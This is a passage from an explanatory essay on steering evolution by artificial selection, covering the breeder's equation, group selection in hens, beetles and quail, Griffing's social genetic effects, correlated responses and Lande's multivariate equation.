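# Steering evolution towards human goals: why selection pressure misfires and what could guarantee the result

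## What does it take to steer evolution towards a chosen goal?

Artificial selection means choosing which members of a population reproduce, so that later generations have more of something people want. Farmers have done this with crops and livestock for thousands of years, and engineers now do it with computer programs. Both choose the parents rather than design the offspring directly, so the offspring also inherit traits that nobody looked at.

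Steered evolution works by the same process as evolution in nature. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (selection), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population evolves while all three hold. Traits don't have to be passed on through genes; habits that children learn from their parents would also work. Evolution doesn't require scarcity either, because two strains of bacteria with plenty of food will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

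In Lewontin's simplest case, which involves no organisms, Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme and the building blocks of RNA. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original. When the tube contained a substance that hinders copying, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without that substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the environment.

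A computer can supply the same three ingredients. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies, varies and selects candidate solutions over many rounds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to select. Researchers who want to study evolution itself let digital organisms compete for processor time or storage space, with no target. Engineers usually write a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, and the program breeds from the high scorers, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest horses. To evolve a gait for a legged robot, they might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls.

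In both cases, a human criterion replaces part of natural selection, but never all of it. For example, a mare that wins every race still leaves no foals if she cannot conceive.

### The goal, the measure and the number of daughters

A farmer wants her whole farm to produce more eggs, year after year. She can only breed from individual hens, so she counts the eggs each hen lays and keeps the hens with the highest counts. Each of those hens then leaves some number of daughters in the next flock.

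These are three different quantities. The farm's output is the designers' goal, what the people in charge want more of, whether or not they can measure it. The egg count is the fitness measure, the score they use to decide which variants to copy. The number of daughters is fitness, the number of copies or offspring a variant actually leaves, whatever the reason. Programmers often call the score "fitness", so the last two are easy to confuse.

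A hen's egg count can be a poor measure of what she adds to the farm's output. Full records are slow and expensive to collect, so breeders often use partial ones. In *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*, for example, Semida, Emam and colleagues (2025) selected hens on their first 90 days of laying. Such a record overstates the value of a hen that starts well and fades early. A hen may also owe part of her count to bullying her cage-mates, a possibility central to the hen experiments in the next section.

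A higher egg count does not always mean more daughters, either. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a digital example, in which neural networks produce their own offspring. A network's accuracy on a classification test sets how many offspring it gets, but copying errors leave some of them unable to run. Its expected number of survivors is therefore proportional to its fertility multiplied by the share of its offspring that work. If a network's better test score gives it 10% more offspring than its rival, but the share that work is 20% lower, it can expect 12% fewer survivors (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88).

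Even "number of offspring" needs a careful definition. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring over one full life cycle, from relative fitness, which compares variants with one another. A variant's share of the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness. If a strain makes up 10% of the flock and its hens leave three daughters each where the average is two, its share rises to 15%. Timing also matters, because doubling both the birth rate and the death rate leaves the number of offspring per lifetime unchanged but makes a growing lineage grow twice as fast per year. Two breeders can therefore disagree about which strain is fitter if one counts daughters per hen and the other counts daughters per year.

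### The breeder's equation

How much does a flock improve if the farmer breeds from her better hens? Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, has a short answer:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the chosen parents' average minus the whole population's average. R, the response to selection, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Multiplying S by the heritability, h², gives R. Heritability ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of a trait's variation that comes from additive genetic effects, which parents pass on to offspring and selection can use.

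Suppose the flock averages 250 eggs, the chosen parents average 20 more, and the heritability is 0.3. The next generation should average 0.3 × 20 = 6 eggs more than the flock, or 256. The other 14 eggs do not carry over because they came from things like good feed, a quiet corner or luck, and from combinations of genes that break up when the birds mate.

The equation comes from fitting a straight line to a plot of each offspring's value against the average of its two parents. In the simple case the line's slope is h², so parents who average S above the population have offspring who average h²S above it. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* traces elements of the formula to Karl Pearson in 1903 and its popularity to the animal breeder Jay Lush in 1937. The formula separates two steps that breeders need to consider individually, choosing parents (S) and passing traits on (h²).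 *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) treats that separation as the formula's key feature and relates the formula to the more general Price equation.

A heritability of 0.3 is plausible for egg counts, though towards the upper end. *Identification of Promising Mutants Associated with Egg Production Traits* gives values between 0.17 and 0.32 for different laying periods. In another flock, *Genome-wide association analysis of egg production performance in chickens* found 0.53 for eggs laid before 23 weeks of age but only 0.09 for the total up to 80 weeks. With a heritability of 0.09, the same 20-egg advantage yields fewer than two eggs. Heritability is specific to a measurement and a population, and it can change a great deal when the breeder counts eggs over a different period.

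Cocks lay no eggs, so a farmer can't select them on their own laying records. S is the average over both parents, so if she picks good hens and mates them to random cocks, she gets half the response, 3 eggs instead of 6. She can recover some of the loss by using full brothers of her best layers. A sister's record predicts a cock's hereditary merit half as accurately as his own would, so by the textbook's formula she gets three quarters of the full response, or 4.5 eggs.

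The difference between score and offspring also has a direct effect on the prediction. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* works through five parents from a population with an average of 30 and a heritability of 0.3:

| Parent's trait value | Offspring left |
| --- | --- |
| 45 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 35 | 3 |
| 33 | 5 |
| 32 | 5 |

The unweighted average of the parents is 37, so S is 7 and the predicted gain is 2.1. But the best parents left the fewest offspring. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring lowers the average to about 34.7 and the predicted gain to 1.41. A breeder who looked only at scores would have overestimated her progress by about half. She can avoid this by keeping the same number of offspring from every parent, which equalizes the parents' fitness regardless of their trait.

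Semida and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much progress selection makes in practice. Over four generations, they kept roughly the top 15% of females and 10% of males by estimated hereditary merit. Heritability of the 90-day egg count was 0.22, and they estimated a genetic gain of 9.49 eggs in the line selected for egg number. The raw averages are harder to interpret. That line averaged 58 eggs and an unselected control averaged 22, a difference far larger than the estimated gain can explain. The estimate is safer to quote, but such a large discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

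The equation describes one generation of selection in a previously unselected population. Its long-run predictions are much less reliable, because continued selection changes the genetic variation it depends on. The equation also assumes that the relationship between parents and offspring is a straight line, and that the line is the same for both sexes. Coyne and Beecham measured how closely fruit flies resemble their parents in number of bristles, and found the resemblance much weaker between fathers and sons. The textbook uses their figures to calculate the result of breeding from fathers with two bristles more than average and mothers with one fewer than average. Daughters should gain about half a bristle and sons should lose a little, the opposite of how the breeder selected the two sexes.

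### How hard to select

A 20-egg advantage may come from strict selection in a uniform flock or lax selection in a varied one. Breeders therefore divide S by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. The result is the selection intensity, i, and the breeder's equation becomes R = i × h² × (standard deviation).

If the trait follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of animals kept determines the intensity. Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, a breeding course's conversion table, gives an intensity of 0.798 for keeping the top half, 1.755 for the top tenth and 2.665 for the top hundredth. With a standard deviation of 25 eggs, keeping the top half of the flock gives the 20-egg advantage and 6-egg gain in the example. Keeping the top tenth more than doubles the gain, to about 13 eggs. Keeping only the top hundredth means discarding nine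 tenths of those hens too, yet it raises the gain only to about 20 eggs.

These values assume a bell curve, and real egg counts can depart from it badly. The flock with the low 80-week heritability averaged 368 eggs with a standard deviation of 48. By the table, the top tenth of those hens would average 452 eggs, 84 above the flock's average. That is impossible, because the hens started laying at about 137 days of age, which left some 423 days for the count, and a hen lays about one egg a day at most. The spread in that flock must come largely from poor layers, and a breeder who used 1.755 to predict progress would expect more than she could get.

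Evolutionary computation borrowed this measure from genetics, as *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) notes. Some algorithms keep the top fraction of candidates, as breeders do. Others use tournament selection, in which the program draws a few candidates at random and copies the best of them. A larger tournament means stronger selection pressure, so a candidate's chance of being copied depends more on its score.

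### What a designer sets, knowingly or not

Anyone who steers evolution towards a goal sets at least six things, even without thinking about them: what to measure, how to weight the parts of that measure, who competes with whom, how many to keep, where new variation comes from, and the test environment.

Choosing a measure means deciding what to count, for how long and how often. Groen Kennisnet's *Practical issues with predicting response to selection* (2024) names accuracy and the proportion of animals kept as the breeder's two main points of influence, and the two compete for the same resources. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the example of a breeder who can make 500 measurements and needs 50 parents. If she measures 500 animals once, she can keep just the top 10%. Measuring 100 animals five times each tells her more about each one, but she must keep half of them. If 20% of the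 variation in single measurements reflects lasting differences between animals, the repeated measurements improve accuracy by two thirds but reduce selection intensity by more than half, so the expected response drops by about a quarter.

A farmer who cares about more than one trait, such as egg number and sound legs, needs to weight them. Breeders combine the traits in a selection index, which is usually a weighted sum. According to the course notes *Response to selection*, each trait is weighted by its importance. The relative weights are the fitness balance. A trait left out of the index has a weight of zero.

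Which individuals compete with each other can matter as much as how they are scored. Maize breeders who selected the highest-yielding plants in a whole field used to make very little progress, because they were mostly picking plants that stood in good soil. In 1961 Gardner kept the same measure but divided the field into blocks and compared each plant only with others in the same block. Yields rose by about 4% a year. If differences between blocks account for half of all the variation, a textbook formula gives about 40% more response to selection within blocks than to selection across the whole field.

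Steering evolution requires a source of new variation. In sexually reproducing animals, mating reshuffles existing genes into an almost endless supply of new combinations. Clones pass on their whole genetic make-up, so one round of selection among them gains at least as much as it would among sexually reproducing animals, but the differences between clones soon run out and only mutation creates new ones. In an evolutionary algorithm, the programmer writes the code that alters the copies and so determines which changes can occur. Chance then eliminates many of the beneficial changes. Smith and colleagues recount the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's result that, in a population of constant size, a new mutation that gives its carriers a small advantage s escapes early extinction with a probability of only about 2s. A mutation whose carriers have 5% more offspring than the rest still disappears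 about nine times out of ten.

Finally, a score reflects the environment in which it was measured. In cage-free housing, hens must lay in nests. Becot, Bedere and colleagues (2021), in *Nest acceptance, clutch, and oviposition traits are promising selection criteria*, therefore put more than 2,400 hens in floor pens with electronic nests and recorded how often each one laid in the nests. Egg counts from individual cages don't measure this, so a breeder who selects on cage records and sells birds to cage-free farms is ignoring a trait those farms need.

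A small change in the weights, the competitors or the intensity of selection can sometimes have a large effect on the flock, or even turn an improvement into a loss. Why does that happen, when the response in the breeder's equation is proportional to each factor, so that small changes should have small effects? The equation forecasts the average of the trait that the farmer scored, under assumptions she can at least partly check. What would have to be true to guarantee that the farm's output rises along with the egg count, and how much of that could she establish before the first chicks hatch?

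## Why can breeding from the best individuals make the group worse?

A hen that drives her cage-mates away from the feeder may lay more eggs while they lay fewer. If a farmer breeds from her, the next flock contains more hens that drive one another away from the feeder, and it may lay fewer eggs in total. The breeder's equation leaves this out because it models a hen's egg count using her own genes and circumstances, but not the genes of the birds around her.

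### Selecting hens by the cage

Hens that share a cage sometimes peck one another to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to prevent it. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports an attempt, begun in 1982, to breed a line of White Leghorns without this problem. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's results. This is group selection, which means choosing whole groups as parents by the group's result rather than individuals by their own. He kept an unselected control line with one bird to a cage.

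| Group-selected hens, over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens living alone (9.1% mortality). Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which surprised Muir.

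The hens laid more eggs mostly because they lived longer. Living 348 days instead of 169 would have given about 181 eggs at the old laying rate, while the new laying rate without the longer life would have given about 115. In a shared cage, a hen's survival depends heavily on her companions.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The comparison starts from a generation with very high mortality, which may partly reflect a bad year. The control hens also lived alone, so we can't tell from them how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages. A later comparison helps with this. In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reports that 20% of the group-selected hens had died by 58 weeks of age, against 54% of the control hens and 89% of a commercial line with untrimmed beaks.

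The 89% may not be due to individual selection. Commercial breeders had long bred from the best individual performers, but a commercial line also differs from Muir's in its ancestry and many other traits. A cleaner test would divide one flock in two and select one half by cage and the other by individual performance. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, describe the hen research as a comparison of that kind, in which individual selection made survival worse. But Muir's 1996 abstract mentions only the group-selected line and the unselected control. His experiment is therefore good evidence that selecting by cage works, but much weaker evidence that selecting individuals does harm.

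### Beetles that shrank their own populations

The harm is clearer in flour beetles. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) kept many small populations of beetles and counted the adults every 37 days. In one set he bred from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control set he did not select between populations, which left only the competition between beetles inside each one.

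The control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine of these intervals, though nobody had selected for small populations. Wade attributes the fall to strong individual selection, in which the beetles that left the most offspring within a population had traits that reduced the number of adults it could support.

Cannibalism is one such trait. A beetle that eats eggs and larvae gets a meal and removes competitors of its own young, so cannibals can spread even as the population shrinks. When Wade tested the beetles afterwards, he found changes in fecundity, development time and body weight as well as cannibalism. Together, he thinks, these changes explain only part of the difference in population size between his treatments.

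Group selection had a large effect in both directions. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Even 178 is below the control populations' starting level. Selecting for large populations seems mainly to have held off a decline that individual selection would otherwise have caused.

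Group selection can misfire too, as the populations selected for small numbers show. In the early 1960s some biologists believed that animals restrain their own breeding for the good of the group. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, points out that anyone who believed this might have expected Wade's beetles to have fewer young. Instead, he writes, the adults ate eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Wade's abstract doesn't mention the preference for female larvae, but the main point holds without it, because Wade selected for few adults and cannibalism is one way to get that result.

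### Griffing's equation

Thirty years before Muir published his results, the geneticist Bruce Griffing explained when individual selection backfires. In *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, Griffing (1967) extended the usual theory to include the effects of an animal's genes on its companions.

Suppose n hens share a cage. Each hen's genes have a direct effect, D, on her own egg count, and an effect, M, on the count of each cage-mate. A bully has a high D and a negative M. A hen's count is then:

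count = her own D + the sum of her cage-mates' M + non-genetic influences

The farmer wants the flock's average to rise. A hen's genes add D to her own count and M to the counts of n − 1 others, so her total contribution is:

T = D + (n − 1)M

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) call T the total breeding value in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. The farmer sees only the count, not T. The count includes the hen's own D but not her own M, because the harm she does shows up in other hens' records.

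Selection shifts any heritable quantity in proportion to its covariance with the score, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. If cage-mates are unrelated, their genes reveal nothing about hers. The covariance between her count and her D is therefore just the variance of D, called V. The covariance between her count and her M is C, the covariance between a hen's effect on herself and her effect on each of the others. Selecting hens by their own counts raises the average D in proportion to V and changes the average M in proportion to C. Every hen in the next flock lives with n − 1 others, so the flock's average changes in proportion to:

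V + (n − 1)C

If C is zero or positive, individual selection raises the average. If C is negative, so that hens with good genes for their own laying tend to harm their neighbours, the result depends on how many share a cage. With V = 1 and C = −0.4:

| Hens per cage | V + (n − 1)C |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 |
| 5 | −0.6 |

Breeding from the best layers improves the flock when there are three hens in a cage but makes it worse when there are four, even though the hens' genes and the farmer's rule are the same. Each additional hen lowers the result of selection by 0.4, and the fourth takes it below zero. Selection intensity multiplies the whole expression, so with four or more hens per cage, selecting more strictly makes egg production fall faster.

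Testing each hen alone doesn't avoid the problem. A hen's count when she is caged alone is her D plus non-genetic influences, so its covariance with T is still V + (n − 1)C, where n is the number of hens per cage on the farm. The breeder's test records would improve with every generation while the farm's output fell.

### Why selecting on group totals is safer

If the farmer adds up the eggs from a whole cage, each hen's D counts once and her M counts n − 1 times, once for each cage-mate. The cage total is therefore the sum of its members' T, plus non-genetic influences, so it includes the harm each hen does to her cage-mates, which her own egg count misses.

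When the members are unrelated, the covariance between the cage total and one member's T is the variance of T:

V + 2(n − 1)C + (n − 1)²W

Here W is the variance of M. The whole expression is also a variance, so it can't be negative, and in this model neither can the expected response to selection on group totals. For four hens with the same V and C as before, and W = 0.25, the expression is 1 − 2.4 + 2.25 = 0.85. Individual selection on the same hens gave −0.2. These two numbers show only the direction of change, because the size of each response also depends on how much the scores vary.

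The guarantee applies only to the expected result, so with only a few cages, a particular generation can still get worse by chance. It also depends on the model's assumptions that the effects of different hens simply add together and that the test cages resemble those on the farm.

Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, showed that both individual and group selection can make a population worse if the groups used for selection differ in size from those in which the animals later live. Suppose the farmer in the example selects the best pairs and then houses their daughters in cages of six. A bully's effect on others counts once in a pair's total but five times in the cage's total. The response is proportional to V + 6C + 5W, which is 1 − 2.4 + 1.25 = −0.15, so the flock gets worse even though she selected whole groups.

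A breeder who can estimate both an animal's direct effect and its effects on others can also select on an index that combines the two. Griffing (1969), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups*, derived weights for such an index so that the expected change in the average is never negative.

Breeders can also select on pecking behaviour itself. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment in which three generations of selection on the number of pecking bouts significantly reduced feather pecking. But observing hens takes too much time for a commercial programme. Selecting on pecking also overlooks the victim's genes, which affect whether she dies from being pecked, along with the genes of the hen that pecks her.

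### Housing relatives together

Group selection has two practical weaknesses. In cages of unrelated hens, good and bad birds tend to average out, so the cages differ little and selection between them is slow. Housing hens with their own family makes the cages differ more, but the breeder then accepts or rejects whole families, so fewer families contribute to the next generation and inbreeding increases.

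Muir, Bijma and Schinckel tested a compromise with Japanese quail, which fight and sometimes cannibalize one another. They selected two lines for body weight at 43 days, keeping 16 birds to a cage and feeding them once a day. Birds that died before weighing were given a weight of zero. For both lines, the researchers used the same statistical method to estimate each bird's hereditary merit from its own record and those of its relatives. The only planned difference was that birds in one line shared cages with half-siblings or closer relatives, while those in the other shared cages with birds from different families.

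| | Caged with relatives | Caged with strangers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight gain per mini-generation | 1.30 g (± 0.31) | 0.13 g (± 0.40) |
| Predicted gain | 1.8 g | 0.1 g |
| Mortality in the second half of the experiment | 6.6% | 8.5% |

A mini-generation was about a fifth of a full generation, so the birds caged with relatives gained roughly 6.5 g per generation. The gain among birds caged with strangers was too small to distinguish from zero.

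The researchers estimated V at 24.60 and C at −1.2, so Griffing's expression for 16 unrelated birds, V + 15C, is 24.6 − 18 = 6.6. Harm to cage-mates cancelled almost three quarters of the progress that direct effects would have brought. With 22 birds in a cage, the sum would be negative if each bird still affected every cage-mate as strongly. The effects would probably be weaker, though, since Ellen and colleagues expect them to decline in larger groups.

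Relatives change the result because a bully caged with her sisters tends to suffer from bullying too. Her own score then carries information about her effect on others. If r is the relatedness of cage-mates, Ellen and colleagues give the response to individual selection as proportional to:

r × (variance of T) + (1 − r) × [V + (n − 1)C]

For the quail, the estimated variance of T is about 223. With half-siblings (r = 1/4), the expression comes to about 61, roughly nine times the 6.6 for strangers. The real experiment had a further advantage because its statistical method gave each bird some credit for the weights of any related cage-mates.

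The variance of T in these quail is larger than the total variance in body weight, which is only about 165 by the same estimates. This is possible because each bird's M acts on 15 others, so its total effect on the population is far larger than its effect on any one bird's weight. The same effect explains why Muir's hens improved in the first generations by more than the selected parents' advantage, as if heritability were above 1.

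The observed gains did not differ significantly from the predictions, but the error margins were too wide for the experiment to detect a moderate error in the theory. The contrast between the two lines is firmer evidence than the match with the predictions.

*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier experiment on the same quail population that isolated the harm more directly. Researchers selected one line only for a bird's direct genetic effect on its own weight, and another for total breeding value, which also includes its effect on the weight of its groupmates. After 23 cycles, the birds selected for direct effects were no heavier, and deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. The line selected for total breeding value had gained 0.52 g per hatch. Breeding for heavier individuals had also made the birds more aggressive towards each other, which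 cancelled out the gain in weight.

Muir and colleagues calculate that if cage-mates are at least half-siblings, breeders can gain nearly as much as they would from full group selection by giving each cage-mate's performance a weight of 0.2, against 1 for the bird's own. More families can then contribute parents, which slows inbreeding.

### Honest and deceptive robots

Relatedness and group selection can have similar effects in robots. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved controllers for small robots that searched an arena for food and avoided poison. The robots could also switch on a blue light visible to others from a distance, but the researchers did not specify what the light should mean.

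The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically alike or unrelated, and whether they chose parents by individual score or by the score of the whole colony. When colony members were alike, or when selection acted on colonies, the robots evolved light signals that helped others find food. When unrelated robots competed individually, they evolved deceptive signals, and their colonies did worse than similar colonies whose robots had no working light.

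Space around the food was limited, so a robot that lit up there attracted competitors. In Griffing's terms, an honest signal has a positive M and a negative D. When unrelated robots are selected on their individual scores, selection works against honest signals, even though the colony would gain from them. A clone's signal mostly helps robots with the same genes, and when whole colonies are selected, the score includes the benefit to others. The light was a useful new ability, but whether it helped or hurt the colony depended on how the researchers arranged the competition.

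### How common is selection between groups?

Breeders and experimenters can impose group selection at will, but in nature it has to overcome competition within each group. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky cites a simulation in which helping others lowers an individual's fitness by 3% and groups made up entirely of helpers do twice as well as selfish ones. Helpers and selfish individuals coexist in groups of 25, but the helpers die out in groups of 50.

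Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026) argue that biologists have nevertheless underrated the evidence for multilevel selection, in which selection acts at more than one level, such as individuals and groups. They reviewed 2,950 articles on the subject for *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* and found 280 studies with supporting evidence, 100 in natural settings and 180 in the laboratory. About nine tenths of these studies concerned groups of organisms, and the rest concerned levels such as genes, cells or communities of several species.

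This is good evidence that selection between groups can change many kinds of populations. It is much weaker evidence about how often such selection outweighs competition between individuals in the wild, since a count of supporting studies doesn't measure the strength of the effect. The authors are also not neutral, since one of them is Wade, who ran the beetle experiment. Most of the studies were done in laboratories, but this is less of a drawback for someone who steers evolution deliberately, because a breeder controls the groups much as an experimenter does.

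### Yudkowsky's warning and the objections to it

In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, Yudkowsky uses the hens to argue that a selection process won't necessarily serve the purposes of the people who set it up just because natural evolution has produced impressive things. The result depends on exactly how they set it up. Breeders who wanted productive farms selected productive individuals, and got hens that needed beak trimming or separate cages.

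He extends the argument to Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Drawing on a blog post, he says managers rated every employee each year, fired the bottom tenth and gave the top performers large rises and bonuses. Traders could improve their numbers by cheating or by exploiting colleagues. The blogger concludes that the company was selecting for aggression and dishonesty, and that this reduced its real productivity.

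One commenter objected that evolution adds nothing to this explanation, since Enron's employees behaved badly because the company rewarded the wrong behaviour. Another replied that firing and promotion selected among employees, whose changing habits supplied the variation. If incentives were to blame, the same traders would have behaved worse once the scheme began, whereas selection would have kept traders who, even before being ranked, were more ruthless than those who left. The essay gives no figures that could distinguish these explanations or show that the ratings reduced productivity. Enron's executives had also hidden debts and inflated profits, which rivalry between traders doesn't explain. The comparison is an illustration rather than evidence, though it does show that both Enron's ratings and breeding from the best individuals ignore how individuals affect those around them.

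A commenter raised a different objection to the hen experiment, arguing that Muir designed it to produce the effect and that hens are unusual because they live in tiny cages with other hens. The commenter added that breeders of cows, apples and wheat ignore such interactions, yet yields still rise reliably every year.

The claim about the design is partly fair, because Muir worked where social effects were strong, which gave group selection plenty to improve. But shared cages were a normal way to keep laying hens, and beak trimming was an established response to the deaths. The problem also occurs in pigs, where Ellen and colleagues describe tail biting and excessive aggression. Wheat is also a doubtful counterexample. Another commenter, an evolutionary biologist who works on agriculture, pointed out that plant breeders' small-plot trials are a form of group selection. A plot's yield already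 includes the plants' effects on their neighbours.

The claim about rising yields is stronger. Yudkowsky himself notes that American milk output per cow doubled between 1905 and 1965 and then doubled again. Ellen and colleagues credit ordinary selection with large gains in how fast pigs and broiler chickens grow and how many eggs hens lay. Griffing's equation predicts such successes, because individual selection works as long as V outweighs the harm to others. Yields can therefore rise for a long time even if that harm makes progress slower than it could be.

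Figures from a commercial programme are consistent with this. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* lists genetic gains of 0.389 and 0.497 for the second and third laying records in single cages, but only 0.215 and 0.199 in group cages. Selection improved laying in both settings, but by about half as much or less where hens lived together. Social effects may explain the difference, but the breeders may also have put more weight on the single-cage records.

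The same table also includes mortality and feathering in group cages, which is evidence against the claim that breeders ignore group effects. The trade publication WATTAgNet reports in *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* that breeding companies now test groups of each cock's offspring on different farms and in different types of housing. Part of the reliable progress that the commenter credits to simple individual selection therefore comes from programmes that already measure families in groups.

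A breeder can't tell in advance whether C will be negative, because the link between productivity and aggression varies from trait to trait. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites research in which selection for body weight in young poultry reduced aggressive encounters, and other research in which selection for egg production made hens more dominant and aggressive than unselected birds.

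## Why does selecting for one trait change others?

Selection for egg production made hens more aggressive in some flocks, although the breeders did not select for aggression. This increase in aggression is a correlated response, a change in an unselected trait caused by its genetic link with a selected one. The genetic correlation measures that link on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it.

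Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for the size of the change:

correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the selection intensity, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the unselected trait. Suppose a farmer keeps the top half of her hens by egg count, so i is 0.798. If the heritability is 0.3 for egg count and 0.2 for leg strength, and r is −0.5, leg strength falls by about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. She would hardly notice the change in one generation, but after ten at the same rate, average leg strength would have fallen by about one standard deviation.

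The farmer can't work out r just by watching her hens, because the correlation she sees mixes genetic and environmental influences, which can have opposite signs. Hens in the best part of the barn may lay more and have stronger legs, even if the genes that increase laying weaken the legs.

### Where genetic correlations come from

Some genes affect several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. One example is the cattle gene DGAT1. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that, of the variants examined, one DGAT1 variant raises milk fat yield the most and also lowers milk and protein yields the most. Its frequency rose from 7% to 29% in the first twenty years after 1964, then changed little, probably because breeders wanted higher yields of milk and protein as well as fat.

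Other traits change together because their genes lie close to each other on a chromosome, which is called linkage. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange pieces, but the exchange rarely separates close neighbours. A variant that breeders favour can therefore bring a harmful neighbour with it, which is called hitchhiking. Ma and colleagues found one of the strongest signs of selection in a stretch of chromosome 23 that contains many immune genes and where such exchanges are unusually rare. Linkage is easier for a breeder to overcome than pleiotropy, because an exchange will eventually produce animals with the good variant and without the bad one. With pleiotropy, the breeder has to look for progress in other genes.

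Neither mechanism explains why genes for high production are so often bad for health. Rauw and colleagues favour limited resources as the explanation. Energy that an animal uses to make milk is not available for fighting infection or carrying a calf. The energy needs of these activities add together, but their contributions to fitness multiply, because an animal that never breeds leaves no offspring, however well it grows. Dividing ten units of energy equally between two such activities gives a product of 5 × 5 = 25, while dividing them eight to two gives only 16. Natural selection therefore tends to favour a balance. A breeder who selects for only one activity shifts resources towards it, and the traits missing from her fitness measure are likely to lose resources first.

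On this theory, the correlation also depends on the environment. It may be positive when food is plentiful, because animals that eat more can do better at everything, but it turns negative when food is short. Dairy records fit this. A review cited by Rauw and colleagues found little or no association between milk yield and fertility in data from before 1970, but more frequent reports of a negative one after 1975, when yields were higher. But farm management changed over the same years, so the records don't establish the cause.

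### The multivariate breeder's equation

In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to any number of traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, with the others held constant. G is a table, or matrix, with each trait's additive genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits elsewhere. With a single trait, G is the additive variance and β is S divided by the total variance, so the equation reduces to R = h²S.

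Take two traits, output and health, each with a genetic variance of 1, and a covariance of −0.5 between them. A breeder selects on an index that gives output a weight of 1 and health a weight of w, so w is her fitness balance. Multiplying out the matrix gives:

change in output = (1 × 1) + (−0.5 × w) = 1 − 0.5w

change in health = (−0.5 × 1) + (1 × w) = w − 0.5

The real changes are these numbers times a common factor that depends on how hard she selects. With that factor set to 1:

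| Weight on health (w) | Output per generation | Health per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.000 | −0.50 |
| 0.45 | +0.775 | −0.05 |
| 0.50 | +0.750 | 0 |
| 0.55 | +0.725 | +0.05 |
| 1 | +0.500 | +0.50 |

A breeder who sets w at 0.45 is selecting for health, yet health declines in every generation because direct selection adds only 0.45 while selection for output removes 0.5. Raising w to 0.55 turns the decline into a steady gain and reduces her progress in output by about 6%. Health's response rises smoothly through zero as w increases, but the difference accumulates over generations. If G stays the same for twenty generations, health falls by a full unit in a herd bred with w at 0.45 and rises by a full unit in one bred with w at 0.55.

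The two effects cancel when the weight equals minus the covariance divided by the variance of health. This tipping point depends only on G, so the same index can improve health in one herd and damage it in another.

*Selective processes bring tag alongs but not always* (Salamon and Rayhawk, 2009) makes the same point without equations. It imagines drawing ten objects from a bucket and keeping the one with the most polka dots. If dotted objects in that bucket are usually red, the chosen object will usually be red too, while another bucket would produce a different by-product. Similarly, teachers who pick students by an algebra exam usually get students who understand algebra, but if the questions leak beforehand, they get students who memorized the answers. The by-product depends on both the criterion and the candidates. In breeding, G describes the candidates, and it changes as selection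 continues.

One commenter noted that the post combines two situations. In the first, a breeder may want output, select for it and get poor health as well. In the second, she may want something she can't easily measure, such as understanding, and select on exam scores, hoping the two go together. Genetic correlation between traits causes the problem in the first situation, but selection in the second works only if the traits are genetically correlated.

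### Side effects in farm animals

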